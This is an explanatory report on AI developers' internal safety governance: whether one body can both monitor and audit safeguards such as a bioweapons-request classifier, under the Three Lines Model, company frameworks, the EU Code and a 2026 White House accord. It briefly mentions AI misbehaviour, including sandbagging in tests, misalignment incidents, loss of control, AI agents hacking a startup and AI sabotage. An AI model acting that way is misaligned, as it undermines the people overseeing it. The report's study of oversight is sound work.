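# Whether one independent body can both monitor and audit an AI developer's safety measures

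## What do monitoring, audit and oversight mean inside an AI developer?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop general-purpose AI models, and some of these models' capabilities are dangerous if misused. A model that explains virology to a student might also explain it to someone who wants to build a weapon. Developers therefore use safety measures, a term that covers anything a developer does to lower a model's risk. Examples include a filter that blocks certain requests, a sandbox (a sealed computing environment in which staff test a model), a limit on who may use the model, and a rule against releasing it before certain tests are complete. Several developers also publish a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is a policy on which capabilities trigger which measures and who decides.

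A safety measure, such as a filter for dangerous requests, can fail unnoticed unless somebody checks, and the people who built it are not always the most eager to check. So a developer needs people to watch whether the measures work, others to check that the watching is done well, and somebody at the top who hears the results and can insist on changes. These jobs now appear in public commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord between President Trump and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must also assign responsibilities for oversight and monitoring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. People use most of the words for these jobs in more than one way, so the words need fixed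 meanings before we can ask clearly how many of the jobs one body inside the company can do.

### The basic terms

Monitoring means that people with a duty to raise problems keep checking whether safety measures work. A single test before release is not monitoring, because users may later find a way around a filter that passed it. A dashboard is not monitoring either, unless someone is responsible for reading it and reporting problems. In AI, the word can also mean software that automatically scans a model's traffic. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists continuous monitoring as a safety measure, alongside filtering and refusal training, and somebody still has to check that such software works.

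Assurance is an evidence-backed statement, to the board or to outsiders, that risk management is adequate. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, adds that such a statement compares its subject with established criteria. An executive who tells the board that a filter "is working well" has only given an opinion. To give assurance, someone would have to name a standard, such as missing no more than 5 per cent of a defined set of requests, and show whether the filter met it. Auditors can give "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, depending on how much checking they have done. They also give advice, which the IIA treats as a separate service, so suggesting a better way to test the filter does not count as assurance that it works.

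Internal audit is a company function that checks risk management, including monitoring, and reports to the board of directors rather than to management. Oversight means receiving reports, questioning management and ordering changes, and a board committee usually does this.

The word "oversight" is ambiguous. IIA-Australia's *Factsheet CAE Roadblocks 2026* (2026) applies the label "oversight functions" to teams that monitor risk from within management. A company that advertises "oversight" of its models could therefore mean a committee of directors or a team several levels below the chief executive. Reserving the word for the directors makes sense because they, unlike the team, can overrule management.

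### The Three Lines Model

A standard corporate governance scheme for dividing up these jobs is the Three Lines Model, which the IIA (2020) announced as an update of the older Three Lines of Defense. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, recalls IIA leaders telling him that they meant the 2013 version to explain how internal audit relates to everyone else, not to be a framework for companies to adopt. Even so, most listed companies have implemented the model, and it is especially popular in finance, according to Schuett (2023) in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

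| Role | Who holds it | What they do | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Managers and staff who build and run the product | Own the risk; design and operate the controls | Senior management, and through it the board |
| Second line | Specialists in risk, compliance, security or quality | Support, monitor and challenge the first line | Senior management, sometimes with a direct line to the board as well |
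| Third line | Internal audit | Gives assurance and advice on whether governance and risk management are adequate and effective | The board, usually its audit committee |
| Governing body | The board of directors and its committees | Decides how much risk to accept, delegates to management, oversees management and internal audit | Stakeholders, such as shareholders and regulators |
| External assurance providers | Outside auditors and, in Schuett's account, supervisory authorities | Give additional assurance | Whoever the law names, or the board or management that asked for the work |

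The lines are roles, and a company need not have a department for each. The IIA allows one team, or even one person, to hold both first- and second-line roles. For example, the same engineer might maintain a filter and report on its failures.

The IIA separates the second and third lines more strictly. A company may have its chief risk officer, a second-line executive, report directly to the board, and some regulators require this. But the IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", because their support and challenge are part of how management makes decisions. Independence here means freedom from the control of the people whose work one checks, and it depends on who appoints the checkers, who can dismiss them, who sets their pay and budget, and who reads their reports first. For internal audit, the IIA gives most of these powers to the board. The board hires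 and fires the chief audit executive (the head of internal audit), approves the audit plan and its resources, and meets the audit head without managers present. Auditors must also have unrestricted access to the people and data they need. According to the IIA's paper, the chief executive may sit on the board in some jurisdictions, and even chair it. In that case, reporting to the board gives auditors less independence from management than it appears to.

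Schuett explains that a board would want a third line because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell the directors what they would like to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, since the directors are legally responsible for risk oversight but the executives hold the information. Under the Three Lines Model, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that figure, for instance because the method behind it is flawed. Outside auditors are more independent than internal ones because they do not belong to the company.

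On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced the 2020 text with a new Statement of Position. Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the new statement keeps the core structure. Marks prefers its description of the second line to the old ones but finds it so broad that it is no longer clear who falls outside it. He gives the example of information security staff, who design and operate controls and also monitor and challenge other people's. His complaint also applies to AI developers, where the team that builds a filter may well be the one that best understands how it fails.

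### Two senses of "internal audit"

Schuett distinguishes two uses of "internal audit". In corporate governance, it means the third line, a specific function that gives the board assurance about the company's risk management practices and sits outside senior management's control. Elsewhere, including in much writing on AI, it means any audit that a company carries out in-house. An audit in this general sense compares a model, an application or a whole governance structure with criteria fixed in advance.

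Before a release, a separate team at an AI developer may test a model with prompts that the model's developers have never had access to. This is an internal audit in the loose sense, but not in the strict sense if the team reports to the head of research, however careful its work. Definitions also differ on whether an auditor is internal or external. Schuett counts METR, a research organisation that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, as an external auditor because it belongs to neither company. He also cites a rival definition based on whether the auditor and the company have a contract, which would make METR an internal auditor. METR does not consider itself an auditor.

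Whether one body can both monitor and audit is an interesting question only if "audit" is used in its strict sense. In the loose sense, the answer is trivially yes, because a monitoring team that checks its own figures against a checklist has done an in-house audit.

### One safety measure, from design to boardroom

Consider a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. It is a program, usually a trained model in its own right, that scores each incoming request by how likely it is to seek such help. Requests that score above a threshold go no further. The classifier can err in two directions: it can stop a vaccine researcher with a legitimate question, or it can let a dangerous request through. The miss rate measures the second kind of error:

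miss rate = dangerous requests let through ÷ all dangerous requests

A lower threshold cuts the misses and stops more legitimate researchers.

Engineers and biologists in the first line design the classifier. They decide what counts as dangerous, collect examples, train the classifier and set the threshold. They and their managers own the risk, which means they are responsible for preventing and fixing failures.

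Monitors track the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous requests that the classifier fails to stop, but it is hard to measure. Suppose the model receives ten million requests a day, of which 200 are dangerous, and the classifier stops 180 of those. The true miss rate is 20 in 200, or 10 per cent, but nobody knows that there were 200 dangerous requests. If reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 requests that got through, they would find 0.02 of the missed ones on average, so they would need about fifty such samples to expect to find one. The monitors therefore write a test set of 1,000 dangerous requests and run it through the classifier every week. If 30 get through, they report a miss rate of 3 per cent. If the developer's safety framework sets a limit of 5 per cent, above which the monitors must raise the alarm, this result does not require them to do so.

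Internal audit checks whether the monitors measure the miss rate properly. The auditors do not take over the weekly count, and making the classifier better is not their job. They want to know whether "3 per cent" means what the board takes it to mean. Say that the test set holds only plainly worded requests, while one in five real dangerous requests comes in disguise, perhaps spread over several innocent-looking messages, and that the classifier misses 38 per cent of the disguised ones. Then:

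0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 38% = 10%

The true rate is twice the limit, but the weekly report still shows 3 per cent because the monitors accurately measured the wrong population. Other faults would also mislead the board. The test requests may have leaked into the classifier's training data, so that it catches those requests and little else, or the people who built the classifier may also grade its results. Schuett lists similar reasons for doubting a developer's tests of its models, including tests that nobody ran, laboratory results that do not carry over to real use, and staff with an incentive to play down bad news. Auditors could look for such faults by attending meetings, interviewing staff, reading documents, or commissioning a red team, a group of specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

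Day to day, the manager in charge of the classifier can lower the threshold or have the engineers retrain it, and executives above that manager can order either change. The board's oversight committee receives both the monitors' 3 per cent figure and the auditors' finding that the figure is unsound. It can question the executives about the gap and require them to close it. Internal audit can recommend a new test set but cannot impose one, because the IIA protects auditors' independence by keeping them out of management's decisions. An outside auditor might review the same matters again for the board or a regulator.

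### Three questions in one

As the classifier example shows, the question of what one body can do is three separate questions, and each needs its own answer.

The monitors who write the 1,000 test requests might work in the engineers' own team, in another team under the same executive, or somewhere that executive has no say over budgets and promotions. Close colleagues of the engineers know where the classifier is weak, but they also have reasons, not necessarily conscious ones, to write requests that it will catch. How separate monitors must be from engineers concerns independence within the first and second lines, and the question would arise even at a company with no internal audit.

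Combining the roles raises a different difficulty. A combined body is one organisational unit that both monitors safety measures and audits them. If such a unit runs the weekly count and then reports to the board on whether the count is sound, its report is self-review, which means judging work that one designed, ran, advised on or approved. This is true even if the unit shares nothing with the engineers. If the unit can also order a change to the threshold, it takes on part of the supervisory role too, and its next audit will cover the effects of its own order.

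How broad the body's remit can be depends more on its expertise than on its reporting lines. A risk domain is a class of harm with its own threat models (accounts of who or what could cause the harm, and how), evidence and experts. Writing a good test set for this classifier takes people who know which steps in making a pathogen are hard. A developer needs security engineers to judge whether a sandbox would hold against a model that attacks it. Loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot readily stop it, requires specialists in whether a model behaves the same when it can tell that it is being tested, and that domain may have no measure equivalent to the miss rate used here. A single body would need either to employ all these experts or to use methods of checking that work across domains.

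## Which bodies check safety measures at AI developers today?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules on who reviews a model's risks and who may release it. At both companies, staff monitor the safety measures, executives make the final decision, and the board is informed. Neither company's rules name an internal audit function for safety. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed less by late 2025. A company may have bodies it does not disclose, so a gap in its policy is only weak evidence that no such body exists.

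### OpenAI

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets out the procedure for deciding on releases. The framework tracks three risk domains: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which a model speeds up the development of its successors. It lists some other dangers, such as sandbagging (when a model deliberately underperforms in tests), as needing more research before OpenAI can track them in the same way.

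Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that knows a lot of biology. Engineers build the safety measures, including a classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons. Other staff test the model and describe what it can do in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI classes a model's capability as High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. If the model reaches that level, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the classifier and the other measures. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several parts of the company. The group judges how much risk remains with the measures in place and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides.

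OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that GPT-5-Thinking had reached the High level. The company's Preparedness team then compiled the Safeguards Report, and outside red teams tested the safety measures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, described this case in its November 2025 comparison of safety frameworks.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can reappoint members when their one-year terms end. OpenAI's framework does not name the members or the chair.

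The board can stop a release. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. OpenAI (2025) had already written that the committee could delay a release until the company resolved any safety concerns. However, the committee depends on leadership for information, because the framework has it request reports from the executives whose decisions it reviews. If a Safeguards Report gives a miss rate that the monitors measured on requests that were too easy, the Safety Advisory Group might notice, and it may ask outside experts for an opinion. If it does not notice, the framework makes nobody else in the company responsible for finding the problem and telling the directors.

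In the Three Lines Model, the Safety Advisory Group is closest to a second-line body because its advice is part of management's decision process. It also shares responsibility with the head of safety for designing and implementing the framework, so if it audited the framework, it would be reviewing its own work.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The framework covers four risk domains: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The same internal bodies handle all four, but OpenAI is much less sure how to measure some of them. It describes as exploratory both its approach to manipulation and its risk levels for loss of control, except those on self-improvement. For EU purposes, the directors of a subsidiary,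 OpenAI Ireland, oversee these risks.

The document also mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether OpenAI's risk management follows the framework. These are the closest thing it describes to an internal safety audit, but compliance is normally a second-line job, and OpenAI does not state who carries out the reviews or whether the results go to a board. Outside auditors examine OpenAI's information security under standards that many technology companies use. Their audits help show whether someone could steal the model or customers' data, but not whether a classifier misses dangerous requests.

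OpenAI also reorganised its safety staff in 2026, but accounts of the changes conflict. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says that the team remains. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes a wider merger that put the safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety engineers would now have a say much earlier in model design. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* gives Glaese the same title, so it seems clear that one executive answers for both research and safety.

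Managers also decide which failures to investigate further. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a procedure for misalignment incidents, in which a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains that researchers report them to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. Those leaders are well placed to understand an incident, but some incidents will reflect badly on work they manage.

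These arrangements may soon change. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to revise the document before any model reached Critical, the level above High. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical for cyberattacks. Business Today reported that the company would rewrite the framework to include stricter safeguards and regular monitoring.

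### Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and some that only staff use. It describes how each model could contribute to a catastrophe, the test results, the safety measures in place and how well they work, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

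Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The two executives then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board of directors, who can therefore see what staff doubted, and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

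In most cases, the directors and the Trust therefore learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They must approve the report only when a major role is played by an argument about marginal risk, which holds that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models would pose much of it anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this approval as an additional commitment for special cases.

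The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of Anthropic's staff, has an unusually broad job. The officer implements the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, approves releases under it and receives reports that somebody has broken it. The officer could presumably hold up a release by withholding approval, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement with the chief executive. It also does not name the current officer or specify who the officer reports to. AI Productivity, a website about AI products, reported that Jared Kaplan took on the role while he was already Anthropic's chief science officer.

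Staff can report a breach anonymously to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, because it would be awkward to report the officer's mistakes to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The board also receives a quarterly summary of all such reports. These rules give directors some information that the officer does not control, but only when an employee notices and reports a problem. An internal auditor would look for problems without waiting for a complaint.

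Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy. It does not state who conducts them or who receives the results, so they could range from a proper audit to a self-assessment by the officer's staff. An Alignment Stress-Testing team also looks for flaws in the company's work on alignment. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might report that a Risk Report came out a month late, but would not have to check whether a 3 per cent miss rate in that report was sound.

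An earlier internal review shows that Anthropic's staff can find faults of both kinds. In October 2024 the company disclosed where it had fallen short of the policy's first version, in a post that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page. It had completed one set of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic ways of bringing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts and counting the best. Leaving these out can make a dangerous model look safer than it is. An internal auditor would look for this kind of fault. But Anthropic also judged for itself how much the faults mattered, and it concluded that they posed minimal risk.

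The Risk Reports cover at least chemical and biological weapons, serious misalignment, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage by AI systems. A separate body may oversee security, since the October 2024 post included a non-binding plan for an Executive Risk Council to do so.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

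For the other developers, the Future of Life Institute's comparison gives the position in November 2025, and their policies may have changed since then.

At Google DeepMind, a governance body had to approve the company's response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, which signals that the model may be close to a dangerous capability. The framework gave Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples of such bodies, but did not specify which one would decide. Approving a response plan is not quite the same as having the power to block a release. The AGI Safety Council also had to periodically review how the company implemented the framework. If it had approved a plan and later reviewed how well that plan worked, it would have been checking its own decision. The Institute took these details from version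 2.0 of the framework, although Google DeepMind had published version 3.0 two months before the comparison.

At Meta, a team assessed the risk that remained after testing and safety measures. Research and product teams reviewed its results, joined when needed by a group from several disciplines. A "leadership team" then approved the release, asked for more tests or stopped it. The Institute could not tell who was on this leadership team. If it included the heads of research and product, the people who wanted to release the model would also have decided whether it was safe.

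xAI relied more on test scores, with thresholds that could lead it to restrict some of a model's functions to trusted users. It assigned "risk owners" to deal with particular risks, which is a first-line job. But the Institute found no body that monitored risk management as a whole and none that oversaw it. xAI also did not define how it decided on a release, and it left room to go ahead despite a bad test score if it expected the benefits to be greater.

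The Institute found no public safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A company without one can still have staff working on safety. Z.ai had 20 to 30 technical staff on its safety teams, though the teams preferred not to disclose what their work covered.

The table sets out the bodies at each developer. "Not stated" means that the public description leaves the point open.

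| Body | Members | Reports to | Power over a release | Risk domains | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Leadership appoints them for one year; names not stated | Chief executive or delegate | Advises only | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | April 2025 |
| OpenAI: leadership | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Makes the final decision | Same | April 2025 |
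| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Directors; names not stated | Board | Can delay a release; the full board can reverse a decision | Same | April 2025 |
| OpenAI Ireland: board | Directors; names not stated | Not stated | Oversees risk for EU purposes; specific powers not stated | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; manipulation; loss of control | May 2026 |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | One member of staff; name not stated | Not stated | Approves, with the chief executive | Chemical and biological, misalignment, automated AI research | July 2026 |
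| Anthropic: board | Directors; names not stated | Not stated | Must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise informed | Same | July 2026 |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees; names not stated | Not stated | Same as the board; can also request an external review | Same | July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind and Google: safety and compliance councils | Not stated | Not stated | Approve response plans; power to block a release not stated | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | November 2025 |
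| Meta: leadership team | Not stated | Not stated | Can approve a release, require more tests or halt it | Cyber, chemical and biological | November 2025 |
| xAI: risk owners | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Malicious use, loss of control | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No public framework | No public framework | No public framework | No public framework | November 2025 |

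### How the frameworks compared with the EU Code

The Future of Life Institute also compared each framework with the EU's Code of Practice. The Code asks a developer to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that its risk processes are adequate. The Institute found no mention of internal or external audit functions in Meta's or xAI's frameworks. xAI intended to share some information with third parties for review, but did not call this an audit. Google DeepMind mentioned auditing only as an example of a possible safeguard.

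The Institute found audit requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they concerned security. OpenAI promised regular outside audits of its security controls. Anthropic required audits of its security programme, and the Institute's summary lists fairly demanding methods, such as testing a sample of the controls to see whether they worked in practice. This was an internal audit only in the loose sense, because the findings went to management.

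Anthropic has since replaced the policy version the Institute read. The new one includes the regular internal review and the yearly outside review of procedures. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes. The board's role may have weakened in one respect. On the Institute's reading of the old policy, a decision went to the directors and the Trust before the company acted on it. The current policy only requires executives to inform them promptly after approving a report, unless the marginal-risk rule applies.

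OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework that the Institute read. The main addition is the compliance reviews in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI describes as a public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the EU Code. The full version may well assign an assurance role that the summary leaves out.

Similar caution applies to Google and Meta. Both belong to listed companies, and most listed companies follow the Three Lines Model, so they probably have internal auditors who check matters such as financial reporting. A safety framework may not show whether those auditors also examine AI safety measures.

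### What developers have set up since the September 2026 accord

All five of these American developers signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to the White House, as reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for an independent board committee to meet by the same date.

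Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have announced an internal audit function for safety, and it is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI has created one. The lack of an announcement does not mean that any of them has broken its commitment, because the December deadline had not passed when the companies met.

Some existing bodies could take on the new tasks. OpenAI already has a board committee for safety, while Anthropic's policy assigns its reviews to the whole board and the Trust, so it may have to designate a committee. The internal team is harder to match with an existing body, because the Safety Advisory Group helps design the framework that the team would check, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer implements the policy. The White House described the team's job as monitoring model safety but, in Reuters' account, did not say whom the team should report to. A company could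 therefore meet the deadline with a monitoring team that reports to its head of research.

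## Do current rules and commitments allow one body to do both?

No current rule or commitment expressly forbids one body inside an AI developer to both monitor and audit safety measures. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because it lists monitoring and assurance as separate responsibilities, but the only combination of roles it outright prohibits is monitoring with research or product development. The White House accord gives an internal team a job that could include both monitoring and audit, and laws in California and New York let each company decide.

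### What the EU Code asks of developers

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code and published the final version in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risks, broadly the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text alongside a statement by those experts, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations the chapter covers.

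Under Measure 8.1 of the chapter, developers that sign the Code commit to defining four responsibilities and assigning them to suitable people.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it at a large developer | Who holds it at a smaller one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee with a supervisory role, or one or more other independent bodies | Possibly a single director with a supervisory role |
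| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or product development, and the managers under them | The same |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and monitoring it, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | At least one executive |
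| Assurance | Giving the supervisory side of the board, or another independent body, assurance that risk management is adequate | A "relevant party", such as the head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent and outside help as appropriate | The supervisory side of the board, which periodically assesses risk management itself |

The drafters refer to a "management body" with a supervisory function and an executive function because company law differs between countries. Some companies have a separate supervisory board, while others have a single board of executives and outside directors. The measure also lists the levels of a company that can take on the four responsibilities: the supervisory side of the board, the executives, the operational teams and, "if available", internal and external assurance providers.

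The scheme closely resembles the Three Lines Model, with ownership in the first line, support and monitoring in the second, and assurance in the third.

### What the Code rules out

Under the Code, the executive in charge of monitoring "must not also be responsible" for the core business activities that may produce systemic risk. A head of research therefore cannot also be the company's chief monitor. Mia Glaese is OpenAI's vice president of both research and safety. If OpenAI has made her the executive responsible for monitoring, that is hard to reconcile with this rule, but the company may well have given the role to someone else. The prohibition applies only to the executive, so an engineer who built a biological weapons classifier could still join the team that tests it.

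Even this prohibition is not absolute. The basic commitment is to define responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits the company's structure. The detailed arrangements in the table are a safe harbour, meaning that a developer that adopts all of them, as appropriate for its risks, can presume that it has complied. A developer that put its head of research in charge of monitoring would lose that presumption and would have to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its own arrangement was good enough.

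No similar sentence separates monitoring from assurance, but there are good reasons to think the drafters meant to. They gave monitoring to an executive and offered the head of internal audit as an example of who might provide assurance. They also made risk assessments part of the monitoring role, while assurance covers whether those assessments are adequate. A chief risk officer who held both roles would be reviewing their own work, since they would tell the board that the classifier's miss rate was 3 per cent and then assure it that the figure was sound. Signatories also agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and a second report from the same person would do little for that purpose.

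However, the drafters explicitly prohibited one combination of roles and could easily have prohibited another. They allowed any "relevant party" to give assurance and accepted an "equivalent" in place of an internal audit function. The Code's glossary defines independence for outside evaluators, who must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, but does not define it for people inside the company.

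The IIA lets one person hold first- and second-line roles but requires internal audit to be independent. Surprisingly, the Code explicitly prohibits combining those roles but does not explicitly require an independent internal audit. The drafters may have thought that "internal audit function" already implied independence, as it does for most professional auditors. If so, a company that uses an "equivalent" function could argue that the implication does not apply to it.

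At a large developer, the case for keeping the roles apart is stronger than the case for letting one person hold both, but it is weaker when a single department holds both. Suppose a vice president of risk and a head of audit lead two teams in one department with a shared budget. The company could argue that it has followed every word of the measure, because each role has its own holder and the head of audit gives assurance to the directors. But the auditors would still depend on the department whose work they check.

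Guidance from the AI Office could settle this question, because signatories agree to read the chapter together with anything the Office issues. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines don't help much, since they mainly explain which models and companies the law covers.

The Code is more flexible about oversight. A developer could have one body oversee every kind of risk, or have separate councils oversee the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons. Directors may also provide assurance, because the Code's examples of a relevant party include a sub-committee. If the same directors both oversaw risk management and provided assurance about it, they would have no internal auditor to tell them whether the executives' figures were sound.

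The Code expressly accepts that combination for smaller firms. It also exempts them from the rule that the monitoring executive must not run research. These exceptions do not cover OpenAI or Google, but they may matter more in future. The drafting chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the computing threshold for presumed systemic risk within a few years, and some may come from small companies.

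Under Measure 8.2, management bodies will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with one of these responsibilities. Auditors need computing power to rerun a test themselves. But "management body" includes executives, so the measure does not reserve the audit budget for the directors, whereas the IIA would.

### How binding the Code is

The Code is voluntary. Its stated objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), describe it as a guide to demonstrating compliance with the EU's AI Act, but not as conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act is binding, and Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not mention internal audit. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it must show its compliance with the Act by other means.

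Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It seems unlikely to fine a developer simply for merging monitoring with audit, because it would have to show a breach of the Act, and departing from Measure 8.1 is not automatically a breach. The AI Office should still be able to find out if a developer has merged the two, because signatories must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility. The public may see only a summary of those frameworks.

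### The internal team in the White House accord

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main provisions of the one-page accord of 29 September 2026. The accord's first layer consists of controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls should also stop models from hacking other systems.

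The second layer is an internal team, which each company will "empower" to make sure that its controls and its systems for monitoring and detection work properly, and that "any issues are remediated". The third layer is an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and the fourth is an independent board committee.

The wording allows a company to set up the internal team in at least two ways. Staff in the first layer could run the weekly test of the classifier while the internal team checks whether the test is sound, which would be an audit. Or the internal team could run the weekly test itself, because testing the classifier is also a way to ensure that a control operates as intended. The team would then be monitoring, and if it also vouched for the test, it would be a combined body.

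Other descriptions of the internal team do not settle whether it is meant to monitor, audit or do both. Under the accord, the board committee receives reports from the teams that operate the controls and from "internal and external auditors and evaluators". The internal team is the obvious candidate for the internal auditor, but the White House has described the team's job as monitoring model safety, according to Reuters.

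Commentators also disagree about what the team must do when it finds a fault:

- The National Law Review has the team determine whether the company is fixing the problems.
- Business Standard's *US AI accord* expects the team to ensure that the company addresses them.
- Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, has the team fix them.
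- Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), from another law firm, has it both verify the systems and remediate the issues.

A team that retrains a faulty classifier itself loses some independence, because it would be reviewing its own work at the next audit. It can avoid this problem by only reporting the fault, tracking the repair and telling the directors when managers delay, as internal auditors routinely do when they follow up their findings.

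The rest of the accord favours the narrower reading. The board committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated", and directors are not expected to make technical repairs themselves. In both places, the phrase most naturally means making sure that someone fixes the issues. However, the internal team has a stronger role than the outside auditor, who only assesses whether the controls operate as intended. The word "empower" suggests that the team has some authority over the people who run the controls. If that authority includes ordering a particular repair, the team takes on part of management's or the board's job, even if engineers carry out the order.

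The accord also does not require the internal team to be independent. In its provisions on the four layers, the word "independent" describes the outside auditor and the board committee, although Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, spoke of "an independent evaluator inside the companies" in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). The committee receives the internal auditors' reports, which gives them a way to reach the directors, but nothing prevents the head of research from appointing the auditors and setting their pay.

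### Whether anyone can enforce the accord

The accord has no legal force of its own, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that it sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It applies only to the companies that signed, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive among those who attended the meeting but did not sign.

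The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises the accord because the signatories state only that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. This is a fair criticism of that sentence, but the signatories later state that the companies "are committed to doing this", which makes it easier to treat the accord as a promise.

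The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices. Mehta explained that these could include a company's failure to keep a public commitment. According to Baker Botts, the FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts links the investigation to the recent wave of security breaches by AI agents rather than to the accord.

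The FTC could plausibly use this power against a company that claimed to have an internal team and had none. It would struggle to do so against a company whose team both monitored and audited, because no signatory promised to keep those jobs apart. The companies could still separate them in the standards they have agreed to develop, and the accord mentions that legislators may later turn its provisions into law.

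### California and New York

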